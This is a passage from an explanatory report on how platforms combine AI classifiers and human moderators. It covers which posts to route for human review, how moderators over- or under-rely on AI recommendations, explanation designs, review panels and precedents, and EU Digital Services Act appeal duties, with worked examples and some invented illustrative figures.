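In the later test, 762 of the 1,000 posts fell into the two states with different verdicts, which with five copies and two possible verdicts always means a 3–2 split. Five coin tosses would split 3–2 only 62.5% of the time, so the copies disagreed more often than chance would predict. Prompts about preventing harm and about free expression probably push the copies toward opposite verdicts on many of these posts, so some of the disagreement reflects how Wawer and Chudziak wrote the prompts.

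The workshop version sent posts in the two states with different verdicts to people and automated the other two states. Under that rule, the justifications don't affect which posts people see, because a count of the votes would select the same ones. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge there that the main benefit of the four states is diagnostic. They also found no statistically significant difference in human disagreement between the two states with different verdicts.

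The same rule probably doesn't explain the later F1 of 0.59. If 250 of the 1,000 posts were highly contested, sending all 762 to people would give an F1 of at most 0.49, even if they included every contested post. Sending only the 127 posts with similar reasons and different verdicts could give 0.59, but only if about 111 of them were highly contested, and the platform would miss the other 139 contested posts. These numbers would differ if more than a quarter of the sample counted as highly contested. A platform would need to know which states go to people to estimate the workload or the number of missed cases.

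The results also raise doubts about what to automate. Human disagreement averaged 0.59 on posts with the same verdict and similar reasons, which look the safest to automate, and only 0.34 on posts with the same verdict but different reasons. The first group had just 41 posts, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the workshop version found the same pattern with another model. Agreement for different reasons may be the better sign that a post is easy. Justifications can also look similar because they repeat the same words from the post, which would be a poor reason to trust them.

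### Contested posts and mistaken decisions

Predicting human disagreement is also different from estimating the probability that the automatic decision is wrong, which the cost rule requires. Suppose all five copies classify the beekeeper's smoker as a weapon. They would agree on removal for similar reasons, and the platform would remove her post without a review. Annotators who knew what a bee smoker was would all vote to keep the post. Because the annotators agreed, the post would not count as contested, so a method could miss it and still score perfectly on this test.

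If annotators split evenly over a post, one moderator's decision may be little better than chance, and the platform may learn little from paying for that review. A panel of moderators or a clearer policy might help more.

Wawer and Chudziak's study involved no professional moderators, and they call for one that compares their method with confidence and votes in real reviews. The new study should use each signal to select the same number of posts, so that none benefits from sending more. Moderators would then judge those posts and a random sample without knowing how each post was selected or what the AI had decided. The study should measure how many wrong automatic decisions they correct per hour of review. It could also include trace length, which Davidson suggests as a signal for human review. It should include the model's answer probability, which Wawer and Chudziak did not test. That signal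 ranked mistakes best in Hu's test and requires only one model call.

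## Presenting the AI's view to a moderator

A moderator in the gardening community opens a post that reads: "Selling last year's slug pellets, the strong ones you can't buy any more." The AI has already classified the post as breaking the rule against selling banned pesticides. The community can hide this classification from her, show it immediately, or show it only after she has decided, and each choice should affect her work differently.

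| What she sees | Speed | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI view | She does all the work herself | Depends on her own knowledge | None |
| "Remove" | Faster if she trusts it | Higher if the AI is usually right | High, since she has nothing to check |
| "Remove", with reasons | Faster if the reasons save more time than they take to read | Higher if she can check the reasons | Lower if bad reasons expose a mistake, higher if they make it persuasive |
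| Arguments for keeping and for removing | Slower | Higher when the AI's own choice would have been wrong | Lower, since she has no single answer to accept |
| The AI's view, after she has decided | Slower, since she may decide twice | Higher if it catches her slips | Lower, though she may also dismiss good advice |

Experiments have confirmed only some of these expectations.

### Measuring overreliance and underreliance

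Overreliance means accepting an AI recommendation that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. Measuring them requires posts with reliable reference labels. In the invented results below, an AI recommended keeping or removing each of 1,000 such posts. One group of moderators saw its recommendations and a similar group did not.

| | AI right (900 posts) | AI wrong (100 posts) |
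|---|---|---|
| Saw the recommendation, agreed with the AI | 864 | 40 |
| Saw the recommendation, disagreed | 36 | 60 |
| Didn't see it, agreed with the AI | 810 | 15 |
| Didn't see it, disagreed | 90 | 85 |

Moderators who saw the recommendations accepted 40 of the 100 wrong ones, an overreliance rate of 40%, and rejected 36 of the 900 correct ones, an underreliance rate of 4%. A platform needs both rates, because a moderator who rejected every recommendation would have no overreliance. The override rate is a poor substitute because it counts correct and mistaken overrides together. These moderators overrode 9.6% of recommendations, and more than a third of those overrides were mistakes.

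Moderators accepted 40 wrong recommendations from the AI. Moderators who saw no recommendation made the same mistake on 15 posts, so the recommendations account for about 25 of the errors. They also led to 54 more correct decisions where the AI was right, and overall accuracy rose from 89.5% to 92.4%. Moderators would do better without the recommendations if the AI were right less than about 81% of the time, assuming their error rates with and without a recommendation stayed the same both when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

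A platform can get the unaided decisions from blind double review. To have enough wrong recommendations, it can add some to the queue, as long as it stops any resulting decisions from taking effect.

### Verdicts, flags and short cues

An accurate AI verdict doesn't necessarily help the person who sees it. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) asked 232 lay participants whether a chatbot's last reply in a conversation was toxic. The correct answer was the majority view of a large pool of annotators. Participants always saw how one group of those annotators, college-educated Asian millennial women, had rated the reply. In three of the four conditions, they also received help from an AI.

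| Additional help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| A verdict of "toxic" or "not toxic" | 48.2% |
| General features of the text, such as explicit insults | 48.0% |
| Cues to what the earlier rating might have missed | 60.9% |

Each cue consisted of a named pattern, such as "promotes violence", a short excerpt and a one-sentence explanation. Guo and colleagues trained a language model to produce these cues by rewarding it for evidence that would improve a prediction already based on the earlier rating. The model received no reward for evidence that repeated what the rating implied. If an earlier reviewer had treated the slug pellets post as an ordinary advert, a useful cue might be the seller's statement that the product is no longer on sale.

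The low scores are puzzling because the earlier rating matched the majority 84.7% of the time across the whole dataset. Participants who copied it should have scored far above 50%, so either their conversations were unusually hard or they disregarded a lot of good information. The averages also don't show whether the verdict failed because people rejected it when it was right or accepted it when it was wrong. The cues had a clear advantage, but it may be larger or smaller in an ordinary moderation queue.

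Working moderators respond to flags. Wikipedia's volunteers can use RCFilters, a system that flags edits an algorithm classifies as suspicious. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (2020) found that flagging made volunteers more likely to revert an edit, especially one by an established user, whom they might otherwise have trusted. Flagging also made people less likely to undo the moderator's action. This may be because the flags led to better decisions, or because people who checked a reversion saw the same flag and deferred to it too.

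### Structured explanations at Snapchat

An explanation saves time only if a moderator can understand it faster than she could work out the answer herself. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), Calabrese, Neves and colleagues tested this with 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with a generic one and 800 with a structured one.

A generic explanation was the text of the rule that the post had supposedly broken. A structured explanation highlighted parts of the post and labelled the role of each. In "Welsh gardeners are slugs", for example, it might mark "Welsh gardeners" as the target and "are slugs" as a dehumanising comparison.

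Moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average. Structured explanations saved them 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, which is about 22 minutes over 1,000 posts. Generic explanations saved no time. In a survey afterwards, 20 of the 25 moderators said they had looked at the generic explanations only when in doubt, and three said they had ignored them. These moderators already knew the policy, so they learned little from explanations that quoted it.

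The effect varied among moderators. With structured explanations, nine became faster, three became slower and 13 showed no clear change. The three who slowed down had all used the structured explanations first, when they were probably still getting used to posts unlike the ones they normally review.

Calabrese and colleagues also tested misleading explanations. A tenth of the posts broke no rule but came with an explanation implying that they did, and another tenth broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation. Accuracy didn't change significantly on either kind of post, so these professionals showed no clear sign of overreliance. Crowdworkers may be easier to mislead. Calabrese and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which wrong explanations could persuade crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post was hateful.

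The correct explanations came from human annotations, because the best model then available for producing them had an F1 of only about 0.53. The study therefore shows how much correct explanations can help, rather than what the software of the time could do.

Newer systems use language models to write the explanations. *MoMoE* (2025) combines predictions from several specialised models, then has a language model summarise and explain the result for moderators. Because the language model writes the explanation after the decision, it may not give the real reason. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* suggests that models could highlight the relevant policy clauses, which would save reviewers from searching through complex rules. Highlighted clauses resemble the generic explanations that Snapchat's moderators mostly ignored, so they might help new moderators more than experienced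 ones.

### Arguments for and against under German criminal law

If a single recommendation encourages people to accept mistakes, an interface could instead set out the case for each option, an approach called evaluative AI. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with an ordinary recommendation in an experiment where participants acted as users reporting illegal content, not as moderators ruling on it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report such content, and a report must explain why the content is illegal.

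The experiment had 450 lay participants in Germany, 150 in each of three groups. They used a mock social network with a reporting form based on Facebook's, which lists provisions of German law. One group had no AI help. For the second, the AI highlighted one provision and gave a short reason. For the third, it gave arguments for and against the candidate provisions without highlighting any.

Each participant saw ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, which were variants of the same case. Each case involved prohibited symbols, incitement to crime, incitement to hatred or illegal drug sales. For participants with AI help, the AI was right about one of the illegal posts and wrong about the other.

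The wrong suggestions were near misses, overbroad or irrelevant. For a post that called refugees an infestation and demanded their removal, the correct provision was incitement to hatred. A near miss might be incitement to crime, an overbroad suggestion defamation of religion, and an irrelevant one the law on intimate images. For the third group of participants, the AI gave stronger arguments for the wrong provision and played down the alternatives, so they could be misled too.

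| | Recommendation with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides did much better than those who saw a recommendation, 54% of whom chose the wrong provision. Some of that 54% may have made a different mistake from the AI's, so the figure is an upper limit on overreliance.

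The benefit depended on the kind of error. According to the published estimates, seeing both sides multiplied the odds of a correct choice by about 11 for near misses and by about 4 for overbroad suggestions. Sekwenz and colleagues write that the advantage appeared for every kind of error, but their estimates imply little or none for irrelevant suggestions, which people were already better at rejecting.

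Sekwenz and colleagues tested six hypotheses, some of them in two parts.

| Hypothesis about showing both sides | Result |
|---|---|
| People choose the correct provision more often when the AI is wrong | Supported |
| Their wrong choices are closer to the correct provision, with less benefit for irrelevant suggestions | First part supported, second part partly supported |
| When the AI is right, accuracy is the same as with a recommendation, but decisions take longer | Equal accuracy not established; slower decisions supported, on borderline evidence |
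| People write better reasons for their reports | Not supported |
| Different AI errors do different amounts of damage, and showing both sides reduces it | Supported for accuracy, not for written reasons |
| People recommend fewer excessive removals and send fewer reports to the wrong place | First part not supported, second part untestable |

The result on removals is hard to interpret. When the AI's suggestion was overbroad, 91.7% of people who saw both sides chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those who saw a recommendation, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study counts these choices as over-removal, but the posts were illegal, so removing them may have been right.

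The detailed results don't support the abstract's further claim that a recommendation with a reason can make people's own written reasons worse than if they had no help. The unaided group's average ratings were slightly lower on all four measures, and the differences were not significant.

Sekwenz and colleagues asked participants about trust, control and responsibility, but they don't report how trust differed between the groups. They also don't give the unaided group's accuracy in choosing provisions, so it is unclear whether either kind of AI help was better than none.

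### When a recommendation is the better choice

Half of the AI's suggestions about illegal posts were wrong in this experiment, and most platforms would not deploy a system that bad. If the AI is right with probability a, the expected accuracy of each group is

recommendation: 0.867a + 0.460(1 − a)

arguments for and against: 0.820a + 0.740(1 − a)

Arguments on both sides and a recommendation would give equal accuracy if the AI were right about 86% of the time. If it were right 70% of the time, arguments on both sides would give 80% accuracy and a recommendation 74%. If it were right 95% of the time, the arguments would give 82% and the recommendation 85%. The 86% figure is uncertain because the 4.7-point gap when the AI was right may be due to chance. People may also trust a more reliable AI more, which would change the rates behind these estimates.

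An AI that was right 95% of the time would also be more accurate on its own than either group of lay participants. Using it only to advise them would lose much of that accuracy, unless they could spot its mistakes more reliably than they did here.

Showing people a model's alternative answers doesn't guarantee that they will be much more accurate than the model. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people a model's two likeliest answers, each with a brief explanation, on questions where the model had low confidence. The questions covered subjects such as factual knowledge and detecting deception, rather than moderation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's 37.7%.

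Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, when it was wrong. In a broader test without assistance, Xu and colleagues found that the model was wrong and a majority of people were right on only 8.9% of questions, which leaves little room for any display to improve on the model's accuracy.

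### Feedback after a first decision

If moderators decide before they see the AI's view, the platform has a record of their independent judgement and can tell whether the AI changed their minds. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* describes how a model could then read a moderator's written decision and point out vague criticism or a misunderstanding of the post. The idea comes from similar tools in academic peer review.

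*AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2025) describes the closest experiment, which tested whether AI feedback could improve community notes. Volunteers on X write these short notes to add context to potentially misleading posts, and a note appears publicly only if raters with differing views find it helpful. Earlier research found that only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever displayed one, after an average of 26 hours.

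Researchers recruited 893 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, and showed each a partisan post. Participants had ten minutes to write a note. GPT-4 then gave supportive feedback that strengthened the note's arguments, neutral feedback that rephrased them, or argumentative feedback that challenged them. Participants then had seven minutes to revise their notes. Another 1,354 people rated the helpfulness of the original and revised notes.

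Mohammadi and Yasseri measured how much people used the feedback by comparing its meaning with that of the revised note. This similarity was lowest for argumentative feedback. Notes that were closer to the feedback were more likely to have improved. Each 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with about 43% higher odds of improvement according to Democratic raters and 28% according to Republican raters.

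However, the similarity measure is flawed because neutral feedback restated the participant's own note, so a participant who ignored the feedback would still appear to have used it. Argumentative feedback contradicted the note, so it would score lower even if both groups paid equal attention to their feedback.

Mohammadi and Yasseri conclude that argumentative feedback helped most when people engaged with it. The evidence comes mainly from Republican raters, for whom improvement was more strongly associated with similarity to argumentative feedback (3.8 in log-odds) than with similarity to supportive feedback (2.2). For Democratic raters, both figures were about 3.7. People chose how much to engage, so those who used the feedback may simply have been more careful writers.

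Telling participants that the feedback came from a human expert instead of an AI made no significant difference to how much they used it. The ratings measured helpfulness, not factual accuracy, so a persuasive but false addition could have counted as an improvement.

A moderator who has already removed the slug-pellet post might likewise benefit from reading the best argument for keeping it, though she might also resent it. Mohammadi and Yasseri cite an experiment in which an AI with opposing political views helped people judge news headlines, but they found it less trustworthy.

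### Choosing in advance when the model may act

All these displays require someone to look at every post. With conditional delegation, people instead decide beforehand where the model is reliable enough to act alone. In the version Lai and colleagues tested, people choose keywords, and the system acts on a comment only if the comment contains a keyword and the model classifies it as toxic. The remaining comments can go to a person or another system.

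If 200 posts in the gardening community contain "kill" and 20 of them are threats, a keyword filter would remove all 200, including the ones about weedkiller, and 10% of its removals would be correct. If the model flagged 22 of the 200 and 18 of those were threats, delegating to it would remove only those 22, and 82% of the removals would be correct. The two missed threats would stay up unless something else caught them.

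Lai and colleagues had 240 crowdworkers write at least ten rules each. Half worked with Wikipedia comments, the kind the model had been trained on, and half with Reddit comments, on which it performed much worse. They could search for a word and read the comments containing it. Most also saw the model's predictions, some with explanations, while a comparison group wrote ordinary keyword rules without help from the model.

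On both sites, the model was more precise when it acted only on comments that matched people's rules than when it acted alone. This delegation also beat ordinary keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, where the model made too many mistakes even on comments that matched the rules. Lai and colleagues had earlier let a version of the model report comments in one Reddit community, but the moderators asked them to shut it down because of its false alarms.

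Explanations didn't improve the rules people wrote. A list of the words that most often influenced the model helped people write rules faster, but on Reddit it made their combined rules less precise. The list included a common swear word that Reddit users often write without attacking anyone, and many participants used it in their rules.

Some keywords work well for choosing which comments to delegate to a model but would make poor filters on their own. Delegating comments that contain "you" worked well on Wikipedia because the model could usually tell a personal attack from an ordinary reply. The same rule would probably work badly with a model that treated the word itself as a sign of hostility, so a community that changes its model needs to test its rules again.

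The experiment measured precision and the number of comments the rules caught, but not how many violations they missed. Reddit's Rules Hub gives moderators similar control. A cautious community could have each new rule send posts to the queue at first, and allow automatic removal only after moderators had agreed with, say, 95 of the rule's last 100 decisions. Ideally, moderators would judge the posts without seeing the model's verdict.

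### From lay participants to moderators with quotas

Professionals know the policy better than lay participants, which should make them harder to mislead, and the Snapchat results are consistent with this. Professionals also work much faster. Snapchat's moderators averaged 18 seconds per post, while participants in the German experiment typically took more than three minutes on an illegal post, partly because they had to write out their reasons.

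In that experiment, arguments for and against added 32 seconds to the median time. If they added as much to an 18-second decision, the number of posts a moderator could judge in eight hours would fall from almost 1,600 to fewer than 600. Experienced moderators might read the arguments more quickly, but moderators with a quota might skip them.

The incentives in these studies also differ from those of moderators working to a quota. Sekwenz and colleagues paid bonuses for correct choices and good explanations, and Guo and colleagues paid ten cents for each correct answer. A quota rewards speed, and accepting the AI's recommendation is usually the quickest way to clear a post. Snapchat's moderators knew the researchers were timing them but had no target in the study, so the finding that wrong explanations did them no clear harm may not hold on a busy shift.

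The AI's error rate also matters. In the German experiment, half of the suggestions on illegal posts were wrong. A moderator who has just seen 300 correct recommendations in a row may check the next one less carefully. The experiment also excluded people who reported harmless posts, so it tested whether people could choose the right law but not whether they could recognise that a post was legal, which is a question moderators spend much of their time on.

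Sekwenz and colleagues suggest showing arguments on both sides only in uncertain or high-risk cases, or when the moderator's decision conflicts with the AI's. The last option would suit a team with quotas. The moderator would decide first, and the interface would show her the arguments only if the AI disagreed. If the AI disagreed on 5% of posts and the extra step took 32 seconds each time, it would add an average of 1.6 seconds per post. This design would not catch mistakes that the moderator and the AI both made, and a moderator in a hurry might learn to guess the AI's answer to avoid the extra reading. A trial should therefore keep the team's normal quota, include some wrong AI recommendations, and compare moderators' first decisions with their final ones.

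## Settling disputes and learning from them

A moderator who has read the AI's best arguments may still disagree with it, and someone then has to decide whether the post stays up. Suppose a member of the gardening community asks, "What kills moles fastest? The traps just annoy them." The AI removes the post under the rule against animal cruelty. One volunteer restores it because the community allows pest control, but another thinks it should have stayed down.

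| Who settles it | How it works here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The last person to act | The post stays as the last volunteer left it | Nobody discusses the rule, so the same dispute can recur |
| A senior moderator | The founder decides | One person's habits become the policy |
| A panel | Three volunteers vote | It takes more people and more time |
| The user's appeal | The author asks for another look | Many people never appeal |
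| An outside body | Someone with no ties to the team decides | It is slow and can hear few cases |

Letting the last action stand takes no extra work, which probably explains why it is so common. On Reddit it also overlaps with the second method, since the moderator who reverses an action tends to be slightly more senior.

Volunteers already mix these methods. For *Venire* (2024), Koshy, Choi and colleagues interviewed eight Reddit moderators. Five had asked colleagues for a second opinion in a side channel such as Discord, and two came from teams that required several moderators to agree on certain decisions. Ordinary members can also form a jury. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) gives the example of the Tribunal, in which League of Legends players judged reports of disruptive behaviour.

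### Predicting which cases will split a team

Having a panel review every post would at least double the number of votes a team has to cast, and the extra votes usually wouldn't change the decision. Koshy and colleagues cite two audits of large Reddit communities in which pairs of moderators disagreed on 13% and 23% of comments. They built Venire, an addition to Reddit's moderation queue, to find the cases where a second vote is most likely to matter.

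Venire uses BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict how each moderator would vote. The model reads a code for one moderator followed by the comment, then repeats this for everyone on the team. If M is the share of predicted votes for removal, the chance that two randomly chosen predictions differ is

D = 2M(1 − M)

If the model predicts that six of ten volunteers would remove the mole post, M is 0.6 and D is 0.48. If it predicts that nine would, D is 0.18. The model predicts each person's vote separately because most comments in a moderation log have only one decision, so the log contains few actual splits to learn from.

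Any moderator can send a case to a panel. It then stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and the majority decides. Moderators can't see which way their colleagues voted until they have voted themselves. If a moderator tries to decide alone, Venire may suggest a panel when the model predicts that neither side would reach 70% of the team, or that at least 80% of the team would disagree with the decision.

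### Venire's tests on two datasets

The first test used 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, each rated for toxicity by five people. For each comment in the test set, a simulation picked one rater's label as the first decision. If the case went to a panel, the simulation added a second rater's label, and a third if the first two differed. Koshy and colleagues then checked how often the result matched the majority of all five raters.

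The best strategy sent a comment to a panel when the first decision differed from the majority vote the model predicted. Sending just over 30% of comments this way was nearly as consistent as sending all of them. For 1,000 comments, this requires about 300 second votes instead of 1,000, plus any tie-breaks.

Choosing the comments with the highest D barely improved consistency. Suppose three of the five raters consider a comment toxic. A randomly chosen rater matches the majority 60% of the time, and a random panel of three matches it 70% of the time. If four consider it toxic, the figures are 80% and 100%. A panel is therefore better at correcting one moderator who disagrees with the rest than at settling a case on which the team is closely split.

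For the second test, 34 crowdworkers applied a real rule from the Reddit community r/ChangeMyView that bans rudeness and hostility towards other users. The model learned from 3,280 comments with one label each, as in a typical log, and the test set had 200 comments with ten labels each. The best strategy had to send about 60% of cases to panels. The training set was also much smaller and the task was different, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from single labels.

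Koshy and colleagues point out that the model predicted disagreement about as accurately as the crowdworkers did, at roughly 62%. The published precision and recall imply that about 39% of the comments divided the raters, so neither did much better than always predicting agreement, which would have been right about 61% of the time. The best strategy depends instead on predicting the majority's decision, which the model got right 77% of the time.

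Both tests reward agreement with the majority, even if the majority is wrong.

### Six moderators try it

In the last study, six Reddit moderators pretended to have just joined r/ChangeMyView. They spent about 20 minutes judging real comments from its queue and explaining their thinking aloud. For this study, Koshy and colleagues trained the model on decisions made by the community's own moderators.

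All six moderators started panels when they were unsure. Five said the model's predictions influenced whether they started one, most often because the model disagreed with them. Four also took the model's agreement as a reason not to start a panel. This saves work, but a mistake that the moderator and the model share will not reach a panel. Two moderators tried to make up their own minds before looking at the prediction.

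Five moderators found Venire helpful for learning an unfamiliar community's rules. These findings are moderators' own accounts of a short trial, and nobody used Venire on a live queue, so the study can't show whether it improves decisions in practice.

Delay could be a serious problem. In the earlier interviews, one moderator said that a decision hardly matters if it takes three days, because the post has already faded from view. Another suggested having panels review decisions afterwards. A community could address both points by choosing a provisional action based on the possible harm. While the panel votes, the mole post could stay up, but a credible death threat should stay down.

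None of the tests included a decision by an AI moderator, but the best strategy needs only a first decision and a prediction of the team's majority. A platform could therefore treat an AI's removal as the first decision and call a panel when it predicts that most of the team would keep the post.

### Using settled cases as precedents

A panel's decision that members may ask how to kill moles can guide its decision on a later question about killing wasps. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, compared past decisions with written rules as guides to new decisions. They recruited 35 people from three Reddit communities to decide whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 crowdworkers from two groups to rate the toxicity of posts.

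People in the precedent condition saw the 15 most similar past cases and marked the ones that applied. The outcomes of the marked cases determined the new decision. Compared with written rules, this raised accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points in four of the five groups. When a language model chose the precedents instead, accuracy in the same four groups rose by 21 to 33 points.

Participants also gave their own decision after reading the precedents, without having to follow them. In the same four groups, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions based on written rules. In the fifth, r/AmItheAsshole, following precedents did not significantly improve accuracy, but reading them and then deciding freely raised it by 20 points. Chen and Zhang suspect that this community's lenient moderation explains the difference.

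For the Reddit comments, whatever the community's moderators had done counted as correct. Such a test rewards consistency with past decisions, including mistakes, so a community should be able to overturn a bad precedent.

*Case as Judge* describes a newer system, CaseLaw, from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. CaseLaw finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 settled cases. Each case that is similar enough counts as one vote for its label. If none is similar enough, CaseLaw sends the post to a person. When a policy changes, the platform relabels the affected cases instead of retraining the model.

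The researchers tested this on posts about hostility between men and women, with four levels of risk. A policy change gave a fifth of the posts new labels. CaseLaw's average recall fell only from 83.9% to 82.8%, while a fine-tuned model's fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. The comparison somewhat favours CaseLaw, since its library had the new labels and the other model apparently wasn't retrained. Somebody also had to decide each new label, for about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases if the changes were spread evenly.

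Small communities may benefit less from precedents because they have fewer of them. Mazzoni and Failla found a substantial benefit in Reddit communities with many recorded decisions, but a smaller one across a broader set of Reddit cases.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Panels and precedents are optional, but EU law gives platforms duties towards people who dispute a decision. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a platform that restricts a post to tell the author what it did and why, which law or rule it applied, whether it used automated means, and how to challenge the decision. Users then have at least six months to complain. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up, so complaints can reveal posts that should have been removed too. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules.

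Article 20 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to reverse a decision without undue delay if a complaint shows it was wrong. Platforms may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. A language model can therefore assess a complaint first, but the article doesn't specify how closely a person must then review it. A reviewer who approves each recommendation after a glance would add little protection. EFF goes further and wants human moderators to decide every appeal.

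A user who loses can take the dispute to a certified outside body. Both sides must engage with the body in good faith, but its decision doesn't bind them.

Platforms must also publish how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed, along with error indicators for their automated moderation. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports* explains that very large platforms must report twice a year and others once. Since July 2025, platforms have had to use a common template, which makes the reports easier to compare, though the meaning of "accuracy" remains vague.

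### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose an automated system removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly, so its true error rate is 10%. Assume that 30% of people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, but only 2% of the others do, and that reviewers decide 90% of appeals correctly.

| | Wrongly removed | Rightly removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
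| Appeals | 300 | 180 | 480 |
| Reversals | 270 | 18 | 288 |

The platform reverses 60% of the decisions that people appeal but only 2.9% of all removals, so the system can look terrible or excellent depending on which figure is used. If the platform hides the appeal button and half as many people in each group appeal, the share of all removals reversed falls to 1.4% even though the system is no more accurate.

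The reversal rate also depends on who or what reviews the appeals. If the model that removed the posts reviews them again, it may repeat most of its mistakes, and few appeals will succeed. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* reports that many users who wrote to the Oversight Board believed software had decided even their appeals. Users can't easily tell whether a person was involved, which is one reason the duty to disclose automation matters.

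Meta's published mistake rate uses another denominator, all the content that people produce on Facebook and Instagram. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of this content in a quarter. The rate stayed about the same in the last quarter of 2025, apart from a brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

People produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in the quarter. If the total was 300 billion, 0.1% would be 300 million mistakes. The 0.1% figure doesn't show what share of removals were wrong. If Meta had removed 0.5% of all content, including 0.1% of all content by mistake, a fifth of its removals would have been wrong.

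According to the same overview, Meta removed over 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. That percentage shows how often Meta acted before users did, but a system that also removed many honest adverts could reach it too. The overview doesn't report how many people appealed against removals or how many succeeded, so readers can't calculate even a reversal rate from it.

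### What the Oversight Board has asked for

The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, an outside body of the kind in the first table, responded in March 2026 to Meta's plan to use more advanced AI. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues wrote that language models could reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions better, and spare reviewers some of the worst material. But they warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked for regular audits of actual performance, with people involved in retraining, and urged Meta to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

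The Oversight Board's first case about a disabled account shows why appeals alone aren't enough. Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after it posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. In *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, the Board agreed with the ban but criticised Meta for failing to review the threats quickly. Meta reviewed the account more closely only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and most people who receive threats don't know anyone at Meta.

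In the same decision, the Board said that all platforms should tell users what part automation played in reviewing their account, let them give written reasons for an appeal, and prioritize human review in edge cases. Written reasons could be particularly useful when a model lacks context. For example, the user who wrote the tomato post could explain that Martin had just confessed to eating two of the tomatoes.

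On 1 October, the Oversight Board announced research on how companies should use language models in moderation. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks for public comments on how to choose cases for human review, handle appeals, and test and audit these systems. The Board has had early access to Meta's new system, but the access is confidential, so outsiders can't check the Board's findings against the same evidence. The Board had not published its guidance when it asked for comments.

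### Matching the repair to the cause

Settling a dispute only decides what happens to one post. To prevent similar mistakes, a team has to work out what caused the error and change the part of the system responsible for it.

| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A filter matches the wrong posts | A ban on selling poison hemlock blocks posts about hemlock trees | Edit or remove the filter |
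| The rule is unclear | Volunteers disagree about whether killing moles is cruelty | Rewrite the rule and add the mole post as an example |
| The AI lacks context | It reads a reply to a joke as an insult | Give it the thread |
| The cut-off is too low | The software removes many doubtful posts that moderators would keep | Raise the cut-off |
| A classifier hasn't learned a clear rule | It misses a new kind of plant-sale scam | Add labelled examples and retrain it |
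| A moderator misread the rule | A new volunteer thought that it protected slugs | Explain the rule to the volunteer |
| Informed moderators remain divided | Five volunteers with all the context split three to two | Use a panel and keep a record of every vote |

Correcting a classifier the wrong way can make it worse. Suppose volunteers restore the tomato post because the thread shows that the writer and Martin are joking. If the post's two sentences enter the training data labelled "acceptable" but without the thread, the classifier learns to accept threats to kill a neighbour whose house everyone knows. The training example should include the thread, or be left out if the classifier can't use threads.

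New coded language also needs careful handling. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, told the Oversight Board that some users write a juice-box emoji to mean Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A filter for the emoji would also block posts about packed lunches. An example in the policy, or a precedent that a language model can retrieve, would work better, provided the model is also given the rest of the post.

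Teams should also look for other posts affected by the same fault. Meta keeps banks of banned images so its software can find and remove copies. According to The Verge Today, one bank contained a cartoon that a reviewer had wrongly added. Of the 215 people who appealed against its removal, 98% succeeded, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case. Reviewers therefore settled the same dispute about 210 times without anyone correcting its cause. An alert after the third successful appeal against the same image would have prevented most of these repeat disputes.

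The team should also test each fix on a few hundred settled cases before adopting it, in case the new version gets the mole post right but starts allowing real cruelty.

### Training on fewer and fewer human decisions

Training a model on moderators' decisions becomes riskier when the number of moderators falls, as it has at Meta. The remaining moderators produce fewer labels, from fewer points of view and mostly on cases that the software escalated. Koshy and colleagues note that Reddit's volunteer moderators choose which cases to judge, which may also bias a model trained on their decisions.

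The model can also influence the labels it learns from. When moderators accept a wrong recommendation, it enters the training data as a correct decision. The retrained model will then agree with moderators more often, and the platform may take the increase as a reason to employ fewer of them. Labels from moderators who decided before seeing the AI's recommendation avoid this problem, so the platform should record which labels those are.

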